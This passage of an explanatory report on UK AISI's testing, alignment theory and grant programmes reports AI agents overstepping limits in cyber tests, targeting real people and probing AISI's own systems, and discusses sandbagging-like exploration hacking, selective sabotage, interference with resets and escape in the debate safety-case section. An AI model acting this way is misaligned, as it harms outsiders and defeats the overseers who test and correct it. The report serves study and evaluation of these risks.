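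AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI found no evidence that it caused real-world harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented harm.

The agents' persistence and the design of the test were both part of the cause. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' protections against hacking, which is common when testers want to measure a model's full ability. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened, and in some of them faulty instructions led an agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within its limits.

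AISI had a warning from an earlier cyber test, which it described in an article on cheating published a week before the discovery. The test was accidentally impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, setting off a security alert. AISI said it had since strengthened its security, but the later test again combined internet access with faulty instructions. The institute admitted that it had not reconsidered the risks of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

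Developers' tests can go wrong in the same way, so the hazard comes from this kind of testing, whoever does it. Anthropic found four incidents in cyber evaluations built by one of its partners. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

The risk of a serious incident grows with the number of independent testing programmes. If each programme had a 2% chance per year of causing one, the annual chance of at least one incident across ten programmes would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. These figures are invented, but the growing risk is a reason for institutes to share the records of their most dangerous tests. A second team can look for missed behaviour in those records without running the agents again. This is much safer than a new test, but it is a weaker check because it would not catch every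 flaw in the original test's design.

The incident did produce useful knowledge, because AISI had never before seen agents target real people in this way without specific instructions. It has since studied similar behaviour in simulations, and in September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on simulated software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI is introducing tighter internet controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. In October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

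### Evidence that a second test is worth its price

Computing is a fairly small part of the cost. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 each on average, so running 100 tasks ten times on each of seven models would cost about $70,000. The time of the researchers who design the tasks, read the records and keep the agents contained probably costs much more. The tests also pose a risk to outsiders who never agreed to take part, such as the software maintainer in July.

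The most direct evidence that an institute's testing adds value would come from sealed comparisons, in which the developer and the institute each record their findings before seeing the other's, then publish both. A list of serious faults that only the institute had found would be hard to dismiss. At present, much of the evidence that compares their findings comes from documents that developers write, including the summary of AISI's tests of GPT-5.5.

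For safeguards, the institute should also attack the repaired version and report how much harder it is to defeat. If AISI had needed 60 hours instead of six to get past GPT-5.5's final safeguards, the public could have seen that the first attack had led to stronger safeguards. It would also help to know how soon someone else reported the same weakness. If a bounty hunter would have found it three days later, the institute's test added three days of protection.

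Tests of dangerous abilities need a different kind of evidence, because they may not reveal anything to repair. A developer could commit in advance to delaying or restricting a model if its score on an institute's test passed a certain level. Even a result below that level would then affect the decision to release the model. Without such a commitment, a company can easily cite a favourable result and explain away an unfavourable one.

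Even rough estimates can be useful. Suppose a test costs £1 million, including the risk of accidents, and has a 5% chance of finding a serious fault that nobody else would find in time. The test is worth running if fixing such a fault prevents more than £20 million of harm on average. Fixing a fault that would help criminals attack hospitals could plausibly prevent that much harm, but fixing one that only makes a chatbot rude could not.

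If sealed comparisons showed that developers' tests of a particular ability were consistently reliable, institutes could stop repeating those tests for every model. They should probably still repeat some, because a developer that knew nobody was checking might test less strictly. An institute could run full tests on a random selection of models and spend the rest of its time on safeguards and on dangers that developers do not test for.

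## Alignment theory and public grants

Developers and AISI both work on scalable oversight, but their approaches differ so much that counting topics would exaggerate the overlap. Delaney and colleagues counted scalable oversight under human feedback, the largest category of company papers, which includes OpenAI's work on answers that a weaker model can check. AISI's alignment team has the longer-term goal of proving mathematically that a training method will make a future system honest, even about questions that people cannot check.

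Theoretical work on AI systems that do not exist yet does little to improve this year's products. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, developers are well placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of work, including theory that may not fit a company's plans. OpenAI wrote this while announcing a donation to outside researchers, so it had a reason to stress what they could add.

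### Turning a safety argument into research problems

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. A safety case sketch sets out the argument a developer might one day make, including the parts that still lack evidence. In May 2025, UK AISI explained that its alignment team writes these sketches to find those parts, which it then turns into problems for specialists in other fields. A complexity theorist, for example, could solve one without understanding the whole argument. The team thought there were already enough problems for ten times as many theorists to work on alignment.

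The team started with honesty because AI systems would have to deceive people to cause many of the worst harms. People could also ask an honest system whether a plan was dangerous, and honesty is easier to define precisely than most other things people want from AI.

The team's preferred kind of evidence is an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a process will have some property if it gets enough resources, such as training time and good human data. For example, the average roll of a fair die provably approaches 3.5 as the number of rolls grows, but the proof does not establish that a particular die is fair or has been rolled often enough. Likewise, the team would need separate evidence that real training comes close to what the theory describes. It still sees such proofs as a promising middle way between testing today's models, which may reveal too little about much more capable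 ones, and completely verifying a neural network mathematically, which may be too hard.

### Four claims about debate

Geoffrey Irving, now AISI's chief scientist, proposed training by debate in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. The method rewards whichever debating model a judge prefers, in the hope that honest answers will win.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, applied the idea to an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The system receives a question, works on it for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre. The danger is that the system might sabotage the research, for example by inventing results. To show that it would not, the developer would have to defend four claims:

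1. Training has taught the models to play the debate game well.
2. A model that plays well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low once the company starts using the system.
4. The remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster.

The main threat to the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training cannot reinforce it. For example, a model might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. One possible test is to stop training one debater and keep training its opponent. If the first debater still does about as well, it was probably already arguing as well as it could. Buhl and colleagues list several such ideas but no reliable method, and they consider this a major gap.

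For the second claim, a judge would ideally consider every argument and counterargument, but that would take far too long. A debate follows only one line of argument, as a game of Go follows only one of many possible sequences of moves. If both players are strong, one game is still evidence of which moves were best.

This breaks down if a debater can use an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither side can find in a reasonable time. Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is subtly wrong. The opponent can tell the conclusion is false but would need years to find the bad step. If the rules require the opponent to point to the error, it can only guess, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being right. Training would then reward dishonesty, and more training would make the models better at it. For this reason, UK AISI accepts that,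 in theory, existing forms of debate would not reliably produce honest systems.

AISI's proposed solution, prover-estimator debate, was still unpublished when Buhl and colleagues wrote. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The estimator does not have to find the flaw. In the example, it could give each of the 1,000 steps a probability of 99.9%. If the steps were independent, the chance that all were right would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The prover would gain little by attacking these estimates, because they are almost right for the sound steps and too high, in the prover's favour, for the faulty one.

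However, an honest argument of 1,000 steps could fail in the same way, so the method is useful only when tiny changes in the probabilities would not change the conclusion, a condition called stability. For other questions it returns no answer, which is safe but unhelpful. The team has published open problems for others to work on, including whether the questions that matter are stable. In some other settings, theorists have shown how to turn unstable computations into stable ones, and AISI would like a similar theorem for arguments in ordinary language.

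Human judgement could also undermine the second claim. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but shared biases would not, and the debaters could learn to exploit them.

The third claim concerns what happens after training, when a model might face unfamiliar questions or stop pretending to be honest. Buhl and colleagues propose that the company keep training the model while using it, with debates about every answer and action.

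The fourth claim requires a calculation, shown here with invented numbers. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and sabotaging a paper takes ten bad actions. If bad actions occurred at random, only about one run in nine million would contain ten or more. But a system that could choose when to misbehave might take no bad actions for nine runs and ten in the next, and its average error rate would be the same. Resetting the data centre should make it harder for separate runs to coordinate. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a system might interfere with the reset, or that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

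### Limits of the theory

The team says its argument is not strong with current techniques. The argument covers only uses in which a few bad actions can do little harm, and the team doubts that the most dangerous future systems would meet this condition. It also leaves out questions that involve value judgements. Even within research, some good ideas may rest on experience that is hard to defend step by step.

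Experiments provide only limited support for debate. It has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but experiments with little or no difference in information have not shown this benefit. This is a serious limitation because AISI mainly wants debate to help judges who are less capable than the debaters, even when both have the same information.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on alignment safety cases more broadly for straying from the engineering practice it borrows from. In safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have tended to use it to justify a system that is already built. This objection applies less to the debate sketch than to most such research, because the sketch specifies how a developer should train the system and keep retraining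 it. But the sketch covers only one danger in detail, false research papers, and leaves malicious code and the system's escape for later.

The work could still be useful if debate fails. Exploration hacking could undermine other training methods too, and one reader of AISI's agenda who did not expect debate to succeed still thought many of the smaller problems were worth solving. Developers might also use the results in safety cases, which Google DeepMind has committed to writing for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to similar documents. The theory would complement the companies' own research if it eventually supplied evidence for these documents that tests alone could not.

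### The Alignment Project

AISI's small team cannot solve all these problems itself, so it also pays outsiders to work on alignment. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported that the total had reached £27 million by the first 60 awards, in February 2026. That averages £450,000 per award. The fund received more than 800 applications, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and shortlisted 101. According to the UK government, the winning projects came from eight countries.

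The table loosely matches six of the projects to the categories that Delaney and colleagues used for company papers. Three are AISI's examples. The others come from Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* and an announcement by the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen (2026).

| Recipient | Subject | Closest company category |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero, a non-profit | "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them | Safety by design |
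| Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere | Rules and incentives for controlling AI systems | None |
| Researchers at Stanford | A training method with more predictable results | None |
| Researchers at Stanford | A mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous system | Power-seeking tendencies, in part |
| Researchers at Stanford | The data that AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences | Enhancing human feedback |
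| ELLIS Institute | Models' ability to detect that someone is testing them | Safety evaluations |

These six may not be typical of the 60, but they suggest that the grants cover topics further from the companies' main subjects than AISI's own posts do. None of the posts counted earlier was about safety by design. AISI may therefore fill more gaps by funding research than by doing its own.

Several developers contribute to the fund. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft also pledged money. Anthropic has backed the fund from the start, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic and Amazon Web Services would supply computing. Google DeepMind is not a funder, but one of its scientists sits on the advisory board, as does Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board.

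OpenAI says that its donation does not influence selection and only lets the fund support more projects that have already passed review. This is plausible for the first round, because OpenAI announced the donation after the expert reviews were complete. But the rules do allow funders some influence, since UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* permits each funder to score full applications by its own criteria. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that recommendations come from a panel independent of the AISI staff who help applicants, and that a selection board then decides.

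It is unclear whether Anthropic or any other developer used this option. Influence could also come through the advisers, who UK AISI says guide the fund's direction and research focus. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, which won a grant. AISI says it considers conflicts of interest throughout the process. It could reassure outsiders by publishing which funders scored and paid for each project.

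The fund may also be too short-lived to build a new field. In February the government promised a second round that summer, but UK AISI later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A theorist who changes subject for a two-year project may change back if no further money follows.

### ARIA's change of direction

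The largest British public programme in this area is Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million, more than twice as much as the Alignment Project. It belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which is a government research funder, not a safety institute like AISI. When it began in 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical safety guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would check the AI's proposed actions against a model of the world before allowing them.

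ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit to develop the machine learning that this would require, but it cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Advanced models were improving so quickly that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon "by default", and he thought ARIA would probably have chosen no winner.

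The £18 million went instead to tools that help AI agents write mathematical proofs and help people check what has been proved. The new director, Nora Ammann, explained in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that ARIA had also come to think timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027. By December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* was inviting teams to build security software with computer-checked proofs of its most important properties. A separate team would then attack the software.

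Proving that a firewall has no exploitable flaw is valuable, especially if AI makes hacking easier. But it protects computers from attackers, whereas safety by design is supposed to make the AI itself safe. ARIA still funds theory that could apply to systems containing neural networks, but some of the money that Delaney and colleagues expected to go to safety by design now has another purpose. When a public funder changes its plans, a research gap it appeared to have filled can partly reopen.

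### Whether the work would have happened anyway

ARIA looks for goals that others are unlikely to achieve without its help, and it cancelled the competition when companies seemed likely to achieve the competition's goal first. This is a rare case of a public funder acting on a counterfactual judgement. AISI's earlier Challenge Fund similarly asked for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to UK AISI's *Grants*.

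The Alignment Project was less demanding. It judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team. Applicants had to justify their need for money in a short note on their budget, but none of the five criteria covered whether the research would happen without a grant.

AISI wanted to attract newcomers. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) told users of a forum for computer-checked mathematics that a core aim was to bring more theorists into safety, including people who had never worked on it. Beginners were also welcome under the guidance, but according to the answers to applicants' questions, people without evidence of relevant work were less likely to succeed.

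The known grants are mixed evidence on whether public money funds alignment research that would not otherwise have happened. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists applying ideas from their own field, so public money may well have drawn them towards alignment. Surya Ganguli, one of the Stanford researchers working on more predictable training, was not new to alignment. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists Ganguli among the recipients of an earlier round of alignment grants, in April 2022. LawZero would probably have pursued Scientist AI in some form without AISI, since it is the organisation's own project. The ELLIS Institute's grant pays for five researchers to work full time for two years, which is a substantial addition unless they would otherwise have studied something similar.

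No good figure exists for what the companies spend on comparable research. OpenAI says it invests heavily in alignment but gives no amount. Charitable funding is a rough point of comparison. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field and Transformer's own main backer, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million, or three times as much, though spread over more than a year. The AI Safety Fund, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, has more than $10 million. The forum is an industry body, but one of the fund's grants is for a study of how groups of AI agents regulate one another, so public money is not the only support for subjects that companies neglect.

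ARIA's reasoning may also apply to AISI's theory work. A problem stated precisely enough for a complexity theorist is usually precise enough for an AI system to attempt, and frontier developers have the best ones. If these systems can soon produce the proofs cheaply, AISI will add more by choosing the right problems and checking that the theorems describe real training than by funding the proofs.

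AISI could estimate the effect of its grants by following the 41 shortlisted proposals it did not fund. Suppose 20 of them found other funding and went ahead at full size. If the winners would have found other funding at the same rate, about half of their research would have happened anyway, and the £27 million would have paid for about £14 million of additional work. The true gain would probably be smaller, because stronger proposals find other funders more easily.
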